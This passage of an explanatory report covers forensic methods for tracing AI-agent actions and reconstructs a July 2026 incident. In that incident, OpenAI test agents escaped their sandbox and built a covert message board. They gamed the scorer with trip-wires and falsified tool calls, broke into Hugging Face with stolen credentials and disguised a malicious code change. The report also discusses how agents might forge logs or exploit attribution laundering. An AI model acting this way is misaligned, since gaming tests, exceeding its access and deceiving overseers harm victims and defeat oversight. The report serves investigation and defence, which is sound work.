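| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured q for agent logs, and q would also vary between records. In Olympic Destroyer, comparing the copied block with known malware supported the forgery, but comparing it with the program's own code exposed the forgery.

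Records can also conflict when nothing has been forged. Clocks drift, programs drop entries, and OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after a day. If each record has a 5% chance of conflicting with a genuine event, about 23% of genuine events will conflict with at least one of five records. If ten of 10,000 events are forged, the checks would flag about eight forgeries and 2,260 genuine events. A discrepancy is therefore a reason to investigate further, but proving forgery takes more specific evidence, such as a list of build tools that is older than the code they supposedly built.

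The formula fails badly when all the records come from one machine that the forger controls. The forger can alter them together, so five matching logs may be no better evidence than one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the forger has this control and can make all five logs agree. The forgery then survives with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.17, which is about 33% instead of 17%. Adding logs from the same machine can't bring the figure below 20%, because a forger with this control can make those agree too.

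Records from elsewhere can help expose a forgery. If the investigator adds two that the forger cannot reach, each with the same 0.3 chance of revealing it, the forgery's chance of going undetected falls to about 16%. Garfinkel similarly proposes sending the logs to a separate machine as they are written. This copy helps only if the intruder cannot alter it, and it will still contain any entry that was false when it arrived.

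### What changes when the forger is an agent

An agent may need only seconds to create each extra decoy, much less time than a person would. If one false trail has a 17% chance of surviving five checks, then ten trails have an 84% chance that at least one survives, assuming that they succeed or fail independently. An agent can also quickly produce varied false alarms, which makes grouping similar alarms a weaker defence. However, investigators would on average expose about eight of the ten trails. They would then know that someone was forging evidence and would trust the remaining trails less.

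More effort might also make each forgery better. An agent could check its false story against every record it can read, and might catch the sort of mismatch that gave away the forgery in Olympic Destroyer. But it can't correct a log it has no access to, however long it works. Automation reduces the work of forging a trail much more than it reduces the difficulty of reaching independent records.

Many copies of a model can act at once, so an investigator can no longer assume that simultaneous activity in ten places involves more than one intruder. Matching accounts from ten agents are not independent evidence if the agents all read the account on the same message board. But copies have to share a false story somehow to keep it consistent. In July 2026, the agents' coordination left about 63,000 messages, and the agents still duplicated one another's work.

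Analysts often identify human intruders by habits such as working hours, favourite tools and mistakes in a second language. An agent has no working hours, and copies of the same model may write and work in much the same way even when unrelated people run them. Analysts could therefore recognise the model by its style but learn little about who was using it, which would make it easier to blame the wrong operator.

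Flooding relies on investigators being short of time. Hugging Face's analysis agents went through more than 17,000 events, so a volume that would exhaust a small team may no longer protect an intruder. But Breitinger and colleagues point out that evidence can be too long for a model to take in, or that software may cut it short without warning. A model may then report on an incomplete log as if it were complete, whereas a person who falls behind usually knows it.

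Deception theory also assumes that the deceiver is targeting a particular victim. A human intruder who plants evidence usually expects an investigation. The agents that falsified tool calls in July were trying to deceive the scorer. An agent with that aim has little reason to forge the logs of a company it has broken into, even if it could. Its story may look convincing in the transcript and still conflict with the company's records.

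## How can a logged action be tied to a real consequence?

An investigator who finds that an agent's story conflicts with a company's records still has to work out which actions led to which effects. They can trace backward from a known effect, such as an altered file, to whatever could have produced it, or forward from a suspicious action to everything it affected. Forward tracing can turn up damage that nobody has noticed yet. Someone who finds a strange new account, for example, might trace it back to a stolen password, then trace forward from the password to whatever else the intruder did with it.

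### From an effect back to its causes

BackTracker, a tool that King and Chen built in 2003, automates backward tracing on a Linux computer. It logs the operations through which one thing on the computer can affect another, such as a program starting a second program, writing a file or receiving data from the network. When an administrator picks a suspicious file or program, BackTracker reads the log backwards and keeps only the events that could have affected that item.

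The order of events rules out many possible causes. Suppose an administrator finds at 10:00 that a file has the wrong contents. A program read a settings file at 5:00, wrote to the faulty file at 6:00, and read a price list at 7:00. The price list could not have influenced what the program wrote, because the program read it an hour after writing. The settings file could have, so BackTracker keeps it and next looks for anything that changed it before 5:00.

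A provenance graph shows which processes, files and network connections affected which others. In March 2003 an intruder broke into a machine that researchers had set up to attract attacks. The day's log held about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program cut these to 9,825, and filtering out routine activity left 28. The intruder had come in through the web server and downloaded a malicious program, but had not run it. One of the researchers later noticed the strange file and ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced the login program. A search limited to the intruder's own commands would have missed this step.

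The filters can also hide part of an attack. For example, BackTracker ignores the shell's command history file because every session reads it at the start and writes to it at the end, which makes each session seem to depend on all the earlier ones. If an intruder used the file to influence a later session, the filtered graph would not show it.

*Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, by King, Mao and colleagues, extended tracing to work backward and forward across several computers, so an alert on one machine can lead investigators to the others involved.

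### Why everything seems connected

Most tracing tools assume that whatever a program produces depends on everything it read beforehand. If someone leaves a web browser open all week, a file downloaded on Friday seems to depend on every site visited since Monday. The possible causes can multiply with each step back, because each input may come from another program with many inputs of its own. Researchers call this dependency explosion. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) describes dependency graphs with over a million links, and cites a survey of technical managers that put the ideal number at around 10 to 100.

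A provenance graph therefore shows only what could have affected what, not what did. Some tools reduce false links by dividing a program's run into smaller units of work, but *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) points out that this requires changing the software, which companies often cannot do with products they buy.

AI agents make it harder to trace a logged action to its cause, because they can act on anything they read. If an agent reads an email and then runs a command, the operating system's log shows that the agent's program received data and started another program, but not whether the email prompted the command. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) argues that every piece of text in an agent's context is a potential cause of everything it does afterwards.

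The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes recording a run as a graph that links instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and memory entries as a partial remedy. An investigator can then see which documents the agent had read before it acted, but the links don't establish why it acted. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that records such links, and explicitly limits them to structural relations between records.

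### Ranking alerts by how unusual their history is

NoDoze, the tool that Hassan and colleagues built, uses rarity to decide which alerts deserve attention. For each link in an alert's provenance graph, it compares two counts from the company's past logs:

Transition probability = (how often this exact event occurred) ÷ (how often the same program did this kind of thing to any target)

If a print service has started other programs 1,000 times but never one that encrypts files, NoDoze gives that event a probability of zero and treats it as highly suspicious when it happens. NoDoze counts an event at most once per computer per day, so an intruder cannot make it look normal just by repeating it. It then combines the scores along the paths leading to and from the alert. This can separate ransomware from an ordinary compression program, for example. Both read and write many files quickly, but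 the ransomware may have arrived as an email attachment.

The researchers tested NoDoze on 191 computers at NEC Labs America over five days. The computers logged about a billion events, and a commercial detector raised 364 alerts. Fifty came from attacks the researchers had staged, and the other 314 were false. With the cut-off set to keep all 50 true alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones. At 20 minutes per alert, that would save about 90 hours of work. NoDoze also made the graphs much smaller, cutting one attack's graph from 8,712 links to 21.

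These results are good, but they make the method look better than it is. The 84% depends on a cut-off fitted to the same alerts used to measure it. True alerts were also fairly common, at about one in seven. Filtering left roughly 50 true alerts and 50 false ones, and if true alerts had been much rarer, most of those left would have been false.

In one of the staged attacks, an employee's script stole a company's app designs and started pointless processes as decoys to set off false alarms. An analyst checking the four alerts one by one might have needed about 1.6 hours, by which time the designs could have been online. NoDoze ranked the true alert first because the company had never seen that chain of copying and uploading before, while the decoys ran common programs.

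The same method could fail against an intruder who knew about it. Decoys made of rare actions would rise to the top of the list. The intruder could also push the real attack toward the bottom by using common actions, and Sardianos and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which attackers evaded provenance-based detectors by doing this. Agents also often write a new script for a task, so many of their harmless actions will have no precedent.

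### What has improved since NoDoze

Researchers now measure these systems more strictly. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes a manual re-examination of widely used data from attacks staged for DARPA, the US military research agency. Earlier studies had labelled thousands of items in each dataset as malicious, sometimes including everything within two links of the attack. The re-examination found only 41 to 123 malicious items per dataset. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly under the old labels and still leave analysts to search thousands of items.

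Bilot and Pasquier's detectors, Orthrus and Velox, found every attack in the DARPA data with few false alarms. Velox uses a small neural network whose only input is text such as file paths, commands and network addresses. Its success made them question whether the data is realistic, since real attacks might be harder to recognise from names.

Results on company data support that doubt. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five recent systems, including Orthrus, on two real attacks. On average, the systems scored a malicious item above a harmless one 61% of the time for one attack and 57% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate test on a Windows machine with 44 malicious items, Orthrus found one and raised about three false alarms. A system called Kairos found 42 but raised 2,821 false alarms.

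Language models can improve tracing in another way, by using the meaning of a command as well as its rarity. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert raised when a Python program contacted a malicious address. The log had no record of Python running the script responsible, so ordinary tracing stopped at harmless Windows programs. The SherAgent system uses a language model to choose searches and filter the results. It inferred from the command text that someone had renamed a text file as a script, and traced that file to a downloaded archive.

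In tests, SherAgent completed 92.2% of investigations successfully, about 31 percentage points more than the company's previous AI tool. It then handled 53,849 live alerts. People checked 980 of its investigations and judged over 96% of them successful. But a link inferred across missing records is weaker evidence than a logged one, and a forger could plant a file name that makes the wrong link look plausible.

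In *Minos* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent argues that an event is malicious, a second argues that it is harmless, and a third decides. Across 14 attacks, Minos recovered an average of 92% of the relevant events, but about 36% of what it reported was unrelated. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) reports that its system, ANCHOR, outperformed earlier provenance systems on six DARPA datasets. ANCHOR tells the model what is normal on the network and keeps a running record of the case.

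In *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) found that adding an alert's causal history improved its ranking. On one dataset, adding a projection of the next 40 minutes moved true alerts from an average position of 22 to 8.5. But more context does not always help, and the benefit of projection varied with how far ahead the system looked. Someone investigating a past incident can read what actually happened next, which is one reason to trace forward before dismissing an alert.

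These studies use different data and measures, so we can't tell from their results how much any of the systems improves on NoDoze. The graphs also remain hard to use in practice. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) cites the extra load on the computers and the time people need to interpret the results.

### Checking against the target's records

A graph built from records on the agent's own machine can show that a request left, but confirming its effect requires a record from the target. The investigator needs to match the two on something specific, such as a key's identifier, an account name or the exact size of a file. Timestamps alone are a poor basis for matching when an agent sends several requests a second. Checking the target's current state also helps, since a log may show that a server created a key but not whether the key still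 works.

In 2002 the digital forensics researcher Eoghan Casey proposed a scale for stating how certain a conclusion from digital evidence is.

| Level | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous |
| C1 | Highly questionable | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too thin for a firm conclusion or inconsistent in ways nobody can explain | Possible |
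| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties such as lost data | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and beyond question | Certain |

An agent's transcript on its own is usually C2. A matching server log that the agent could not reach raises it to C4, but a second log from the same machine does not. The levels are not measured probabilities, so "probable" does not mean right in, say, 80% of cases. An investigator should rate each conclusion separately, because there may be C5 evidence that an agent logged in and that a file later disappeared, but only weak evidence that the agent deleted it.

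### When several agents could have done it

Under the usual "but for" test of causation, in law and in everyday life, an action caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without the action. The test works well when one agent acts alone. But suppose agent A deletes a database that agents B and C would have deleted if A had not. By this test, A did not cause the loss, because the database would have been deleted anyway. B and C did not cause it either, so no agent counts as the cause.

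This can easily happen with agents, because many copies may have the same task and access. Sardianos and colleagues warn that agents could also exploit it by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that no single one seems to matter. They call this attribution laundering.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of causation that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, an investigator may hold some other facts as they actually were and then ask whether removing the action changes the outcome. If we hold fixed that B and C deleted nothing, the database would have survived without A's action, so A's action is the cause.

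Tying an action to a consequence is harder if agents A and B both delete the database at the same moment, because removing either deletion alone changes nothing. Under Halpern's 2015 definition of causation, the two deletions together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under earlier versions, each deletion is a cause, because the investigator can test one while imagining that the other had not happened. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility builds on an earlier version. It equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the action made a difference. Here k is 1, so each agent's responsibility is one half.

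HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues proposed in August 2026, would apply the 2015 version by re-running the recorded incident with one or more agents removed. Let v be the drop in the probability of harm when an agent or group is removed and the rest are free to react. HANSARD then compares removing everyone with removing one agent at a time:

ρ = (v for all agents together − sum of v for each agent alone) ÷ v for all agents together

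| Invented case with three agents | v for all | Sum of single v's | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deletes the database; B and C would have stepped in | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C all delete it at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A deletes it; B and C would not have | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A steals the password, B logs in, C deletes it; each step is necessary | 1 | 3 | −2 |

A ρ value near 1 means that the harm came from the group and that removing any one agent would not have prevented it. Spreading an act across more agents therefore raises ρ rather than hiding the act. But ρ is the same for the top two cases, so HANSARD separates them by holding other agents' behaviour fixed. In the top case, this identifies A. When all three agents delete the database at once, the search finds no single cause. HANSARD would then report only that it found none within its search limit, which is "never exoneration".

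HANSARD also divides responsibility among the agents with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each member contributes to every possible group. In the top case, this gives each agent a third, even though B and C never touched the database. These shares are a poor guide to who deleted the database, though they may fairly measure the danger each agent posed. Sardianos and colleagues sensibly report causes, responsibility and accountability separately. Accountability concerns the people or organisations behind the agents, and depends on what they could have foreseen and controlled.

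The strength of the evidence limits what HANSARD lets an investigator conclude.

| Tier | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story that fits the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one source, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | A description of what the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus re-runs in which removing the event changes the outcome | A claim of causation |
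| E3 | E2, plus independent records from separately controlled systems | A claim that names a responsible person or organisation |

Under HANSARD's tiers, every finding stays at E0 if nobody set up sealed recording before the incident. This is much stricter than Casey's scale, under which ordinary logs from two unconnected companies could reach C4. Casey's scale is more useful for incidents that have already happened, and HANSARD's tiers for deciding what to record in future.

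Nobody has built HANSARD, and re-running an incident may be the weakest part of its design. The same agent can behave differently each time, so one re-run is little evidence. If 20 re-runs without agent A all end harmlessly, the true chance of harm without A could still be as high as about 17%, using a 95% confidence interval. If a provider changes a commercial model without notice, it may be impossible to reproduce the original behaviour. Sardianos and colleagues would withhold E2 when it is impossible.

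### Where the action came from

Knowing that an agent caused something does not show whether anyone asked for it. Gruber and Hilgert, who studied the OpenClaw assistant, sort actions by origin into four classes:

- **Instructed:** the user directly asked for the action.
- **Interpreted:** the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction.
- **Initiated by the agent:** the agent decided on it without a request.
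- **Indeterminate:** the evidence does not settle the matter.

To classify an action, the investigator reads backward through the transcript and checks whether the agent's reasoning cites a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or its own earlier thoughts. Transcript labels can be misleading. For example, when OpenClaw hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript lists the request as coming from a "user", although another agent wrote it. The investigator has to follow the link to the parent agent's transcript to find out whether a person asked for anything.

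An agent may carry out the same request in different ways, so repeating the request will not necessarily show what happened the first time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties. An investigator who looks for only one of these traces might wrongly conclude that the agent did not act on the request.

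None of the four classes is specifically for actions that an outsider prompted by hiding instructions in a web page or email. The user didn't ask for such an action, but calling it the agent's own idea would be misleading. *Agent libOS* describes AttriGuard, a method that replays the agent's decision under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted material.

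### Eight actions and their verdicts

In this invented case, an employee tells an agent on Friday to fix the Monday sales report and delete last year's report archive. On Monday the report arrives with everybody's salary in it. Investigators collect the agent's transcript and the logs of five other systems, none of which the agent could alter. One of these systems is the network gateway, which carries all traffic leaving the agent's machine.

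| No. | Agent's transcript | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02: tries to log in to the database with the report's account; error | Database: rejected login, wrong password |
| 2 | 09:04: logs in with an administrator's password from the report's script; success | Database: administrator login from the agent's machine |
| 3 | 09:07: corrects a date in the script; success | Code server: one line changed |
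| 4 | 09:09: gives the report access to the payroll table; success | Database: access granted. Mail server: report with salaries sent to 40 people on Monday |
| 5 | 09:12: writes "Copied the full customer list to outside storage"; no tool call | Database: no query on the customer table. Gateway: 3 MB left the machine all day; the list is 2 GB |
| 6 | 09:14: deletes 4,000 files from a folder called FINANCE-BACKUP; success | File server: 4,000 deletions and an alarm. The files were empty test copies that a program recreates nightly |
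| 7 | No entry | Database, 09:14: new administrator account, created in the session from action 2 |
| 8 | 09:20: deletes last year's report archive; success | File server: archive deleted. A clean-up program was due to delete it at 09:30 |

The investigators first trace the salaries back through the mail server to the report, then to the report's new access to payroll, and then to the administrator's session. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the report needed staff costs, so it apparently treated the change as part of the repair. The investigators then trace forward from the same session and find the new account, which is missing from the transcript.

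| No. | Verdict | Origin | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise | Interpreted | C4 |
| 2 | Impact: the agent holds a working administrator's password | Initiated by the agent | C4 |
| 3 | Impact, as requested | Instructed | C4 |
| 4 | Impact, followed by harm | Interpreted | C5 |
| 5 | False claim, no impact | Indeterminate | C0 for the theft |
| 6 | No impact, possible decoy | Indeterminate | C4 for the deletion, C3 for the decoy |
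| 7 | Impact: an unauthorised account exists | Indeterminate | C4 for the account, C3 that the agent made it |
| 8 | Impact, as requested | Instructed | C4 |

The rejected login changed nothing, but it helps explain why the agent looked for another password. An investigator can leave it out of a list of damage but should keep it in the account of what happened.

Checking the claimed theft requires both the gateway record and the database log. The gateway record rules out a copy of the whole list, but 3 MB could still hold thousands of customers' details. The database log rules out a partial copy as well, if it records every read and the agent couldn't reach another copy of the list.

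The 4,000 deletions set off an alarm in the same minute that somebody created the new account, so the deletions may have been a decoy. But the agent had instructions to delete an old archive and may have interpreted them too broadly. Without the agent's reasoning, or some sign that it knew about the alarm, the investigators cannot tell which explanation is right. Either way, they should deal with the new account first, because it may still work.

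A clean-up program would have deleted the archive ten minutes later anyway, so under a strict but-for test the agent did not cause its loss. Under Halpern's account the agent did, because the program had not yet deleted anything. The company is no worse off, since it wanted the archive gone.

### No evidence of access, and evidence of no access

After an intrusion, a company may announce that it has "no evidence" that anyone accessed its customers' data. It can say this even if it had no log to check, so the announcement is evidence of no access only if the company checked a complete log and found nothing.

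The difference depends on how likely the log was to record an access if there had been one. Call that chance c, and let p be the probability of access before anyone looks at the log. If the log has no entry, the probability becomes:

p(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

| Chance that the log would show an access | Probability of access after finding no entry, if p was 50% | If p was 90% |
|---|---|---|
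| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

If a log could never have recorded an access, finding it empty doesn't change the probability that the access happened. If the intruder had the means and a reason to look, that probability might be 90% before anyone checks the log. Finding no entry in a log that records 90% of accesses would then lower it only to close to half.

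To estimate c, investigators need to know whether the system logs reads as well as changes, how long it keeps the entries, and whether the intruder could have erased them or switched logging off. OpenClaw, for example, deletes the runtime log from the day of an access if the program restarts two days later, whatever the agent did. Investigators can also read a test record and check that an entry appears.

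In the invented case, the new administrator account stayed open all weekend. Suppose the database logs every read of the customer table but no reads of the supplier contracts, and the investigators confirm that nobody changed the logging settings or read a copy of the table elsewhere. If the log shows no reads by the account, the company can tell its customers that nobody used it to read their data. It can't tell its suppliers whether anyone read their contracts, because those reads weren't logged.

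## How was the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed?

In its notice of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. It made a stronger claim about its published software, which it had verified was clean. It did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data. By late August, investigators had reconstructed the break-in from two sets of evidence. Hugging Face used its own logs and a machine that the agents had used as a base. METR and Redwood Research, working inside OpenAI, used the agents' transcripts and their messages to one another.

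### The victim's records

The agents attacked Hugging Face from a third party's code sandbox, which a customer of the cloud provider Modal had set up for CyberGym, a benchmark much like ExploitGym. They broke into the sandbox on 9 July and used it because it gave them freer access to the internet than OpenAI's own machines did. While Hugging Face was shutting the intruders out, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox, a kind of record that victims seldom get. It worked out which commands the agents had run and matched these with records from its own servers.

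Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July as a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It covers about 17,600 actions, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. An animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives the exact total as 17,613. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze, breaks the total down by day.

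| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

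Not all of these actions were against Hugging Face's servers, because the 28% dated 9 and 10 July came before the break-in. METR dates the first successful read of a file on those servers to about 04:40 on 11 July, which fits Hugging Face's estimate that the intruder was inside for roughly two and a half days. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

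Grouping the actions saved less reading than it does with ordinary security alerts. The clusters averaged fewer than three actions each, so grouping cut the number of items to review by less than two-thirds. The agents kept changing their approach, so there were probably few exact repeats.

Much of the material was also unreadable at first because the agents had split their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with XOR, which combines data with a key and can be reversed by applying the same key again. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords, access keys and other secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that the key had leaked into the logs in scattered places. Hugging Face found it using an AI model that it ran on its own machines, after hosted models had refused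 the work.

Until then, failing to find a credential in the logs was very weak evidence that the agents had not taken it. Suppose investigators thought it 50% likely that the agents had taken a particular password, and a plain search had a 25% chance of revealing the theft. Finding nothing would have lowered the probability only to about 43%.

Hugging Face's security software picked up signs of the attack while it was going on, but the alarm did not reach the staff on call as it should have. The summaries differ on why. According to ZenML, an AI system connected the signals correctly but did not rate them as serious enough to call anyone in, while noze reports that the signals were not connected either. The main attack fell on a weekend. By 16 July, according to its notice, Hugging Face had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day.

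### What changed between the notice and the timeline

Eleven days of further work changed several of Hugging Face's findings.

| Question | Notice of 16 July | Timeline of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | Agents running on an unknown model | OpenAI models taking a test |
| From where? | A "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" | Mainly one outside service, which created the sandboxes |
| How did they get in? | Two flaws that let them run code | One flaw that let them read files, then one that let them run code |
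| Did they reach customers' data? | Not yet known | Five datasets of test solutions, and some records of searches |
| What was the rest of the activity? | "Decoy activity" | "Most actions went nowhere" |

The security company Elastic also noted the correction about how the agents got in. The correction matters for tracing the intrusion because the agents first read files, which gave them the credentials they used later. An investigator who looked only for malicious code would have placed the start of the intrusion too late.

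Hugging Face then listed the effects it could confirm. The agents had read an internal database but not changed it. They had gained administrator control over several server clusters because one shared credential granted far more access than intended. They had also gained permission to change the company's code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. The published software still matched its expected digests, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes.

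The digests are good evidence that nobody altered the software, as long as the agents could not also alter the list of expected values. The evidence about the database is weaker, because Hugging Face used network traffic records to rule out bulk copying, and such records can easily miss a small copy. METR found that the agents shared several private database records on their message board.

On 12 July the agents used a stolen key to join the company's private network, from which they could reach 181 devices. This doesn't show that they entered all 181 devices.

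According to the notice, Hugging Face's analysis had already separated real impact from "decoy activity", but neither noze nor ZenML mentions a decoy in its detailed summary of the timeline. In its closing analysis, Hugging Face describes the successful path as "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones. "Decoy activity" was most likely a loose name for those failures. On 16 July the company still thought the attacker might be a criminal with a modified model, who would have had an obvious reason to plant false trails.

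The agents did mislead Hugging Face in at least one other way. METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of the company's private code repositories, with a false and harmless-sounding description. Bell and Whaley would call this repackaging, because it disguised the action instead of drawing attention elsewhere. An investigator with only Hugging Face's records could have found the proposal and seen that the description was wrong. The transcript also shows that the agent asked other agents for approval beforehand.

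### The investigation inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research visited OpenAI three times, on 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had selected the data, and each visit led them to revise their account substantially.

The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could not question the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that the investigators also used for their analysis agents. Those analysis agents did most of the reading and made some errors. The computing would have cost about $400,000, but OpenAI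 provided it free.

The investigation's two main sources were a copy that OpenAI made of the message board on 20 July and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

To make the board readable, METR first kept only the 1.2 million entries with the agents' message prefix, "zz". It then used search patterns to sort about 93% of those into types. METR identified 5,855 files among them and could reassemble 4,489. Most of the unsorted entries were probably also pieces of files. Allowing for these, METR estimated that the board held over 70,000 messages and files.

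METR traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, because the board alone did not show who had read a message or what they did next. In one case this connected the work of more than a dozen agents over two days, a story that no single transcript contains in full. On 9 July an agent called 49903 suggested setting a trip-wire, a small program that would keep running after an agent handed in its answer and report to the board when the scorer opened the file with the hidden string. A few agents soon got it to work, but their trip-wires usually reported only that some program had read the file. Another agent later revived the idea and had others recruit volunteers who were near the end of their runs. The attempts on 10 July seem to have failed, but on 11 July one volunteer's trip-wire sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

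### Were the transcripts complete?

At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The transcripts later turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity.

A search like that misses the events that led up to an attack. The agents had spent days trying to fool the scorer before most of them turned to Hugging Face, and an agent that worked only on the scorer might never have mentioned Hugging Face. The search also makes attackers look more common than they were, because it selects agents that took part.

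The gaps led to at least one misreading. The word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages, was part of an agent's name, but METR took it for a stage of a large joint project. The investigators learned this only on their third visit, when OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a different method. OpenAI had searched this time for any agent whose transcript mentioned the board's address followed by "zz", whether or not the agent had attacked anyone.

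To check how complete the larger set of transcripts was, METR picked 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and looked for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93, so the true share could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%. METR concluded that agents in its set had written well over 95% of the messages, but that its transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity, because most were missing a small part of what the agent did. Sometimes an agent's container, the isolated environment where it ran, reverted to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript.

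This is a better test than counting transcripts because it starts from evidence outside them. But it measures only what agents posted on that board. Agents also exchanged files through other services, including Hugging Face itself, and a sample from the board cannot show how many of those exchanges METR missed. METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that such exchanges were a small minority. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages that agents passed through Artifactory. METR found this estimate consistent with what it saw but did not check it carefully.

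Some of METR's findings rest on much smaller samples. To judge how much influence one coordinating agent had, METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine (30%) had received work that led back to it. The true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. METR also used samples of 10 to 30 transcripts from the earlier, incomplete set to check whether agents knew that their behaviour was unintended. It found strong evidence that they often did, but samples this small cannot give a precise rate.

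### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told METR that it lacked the time and computing power to recover them. METR therefore estimated the times on its second visit, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so that METR could check its estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

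A few large timestamp errors hardly affect most of METR's graphs, which show the activity of hundreds of agents by the hour, but they can reverse the apparent order of two actions. An investigator tracing an effect back to its cause rules out any action recorded after the effect, so an action whose timestamp is nine hours too late could be excluded even if it was the real cause.

The messages provide a partial check on the estimated times. If an agent quotes a message from the board, it must have done so after somebody posted that message, whatever the estimate. Hugging Face's logs can also establish when a particular request arrived. METR's estimates are more trustworthy where they agree with such evidence, as with the break-in on the morning of 11 July.

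### Which messages mattered

Counting messages gives a routine greeting the same weight as a working attack, so METR also weighted messages by how much they changed what other agents did. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of the messages that METR's system classed as very important.

A message can have a high weight without having any impact outside the group. The highest-ranked message, posted at about 17:00 on 9 July, contained code for placing altered programs in Artifactory's store. The agents hoped the test would load these instead of their assigned targets, which for many agents were impossible to exploit. The message redirected a great deal of work, but the plan apparently failed, since METR never saw the swap succeed.

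An agent may do serious damage by quietly using a stolen password, without changing what any other agent does. Someone investigating the harm to Hugging Face would therefore need to rank actions by their effects on its servers. METR's weights would be useful mainly for finding out how the agents came to attack.

### The warning signs

OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble before July. Its technical report traces the problem to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not access. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent, which needed a protein database, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own.

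| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders in charge of incident response still did not recognise the board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a sweep of the internal network, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
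| 4–5 July | Artifactory went down, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws |
| 19 July | Staff found suspicious activity on internal systems | OpenAI investigated, then contacted Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest chance to act. The agents had gained administrator access the day before and kept it for another week. The staff who looked into the alert had already found that agents were using Artifactory to send messages and to reach other parts of the network. One plausible reason the test was allowed to continue is that it was meant to see how well agents could attack software, so an alert about an attack would have looked like the test working as planned.

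After the outage, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a flaw in Artifactory. It reported the flaw to the software's maker and restarted the tests on 7 July. This stopped the agents from taking control in the same way, but they kept looking for ways to communicate, and the next day they started writing messages in folder names. According to OpenAI, the agents that did this came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier message board.

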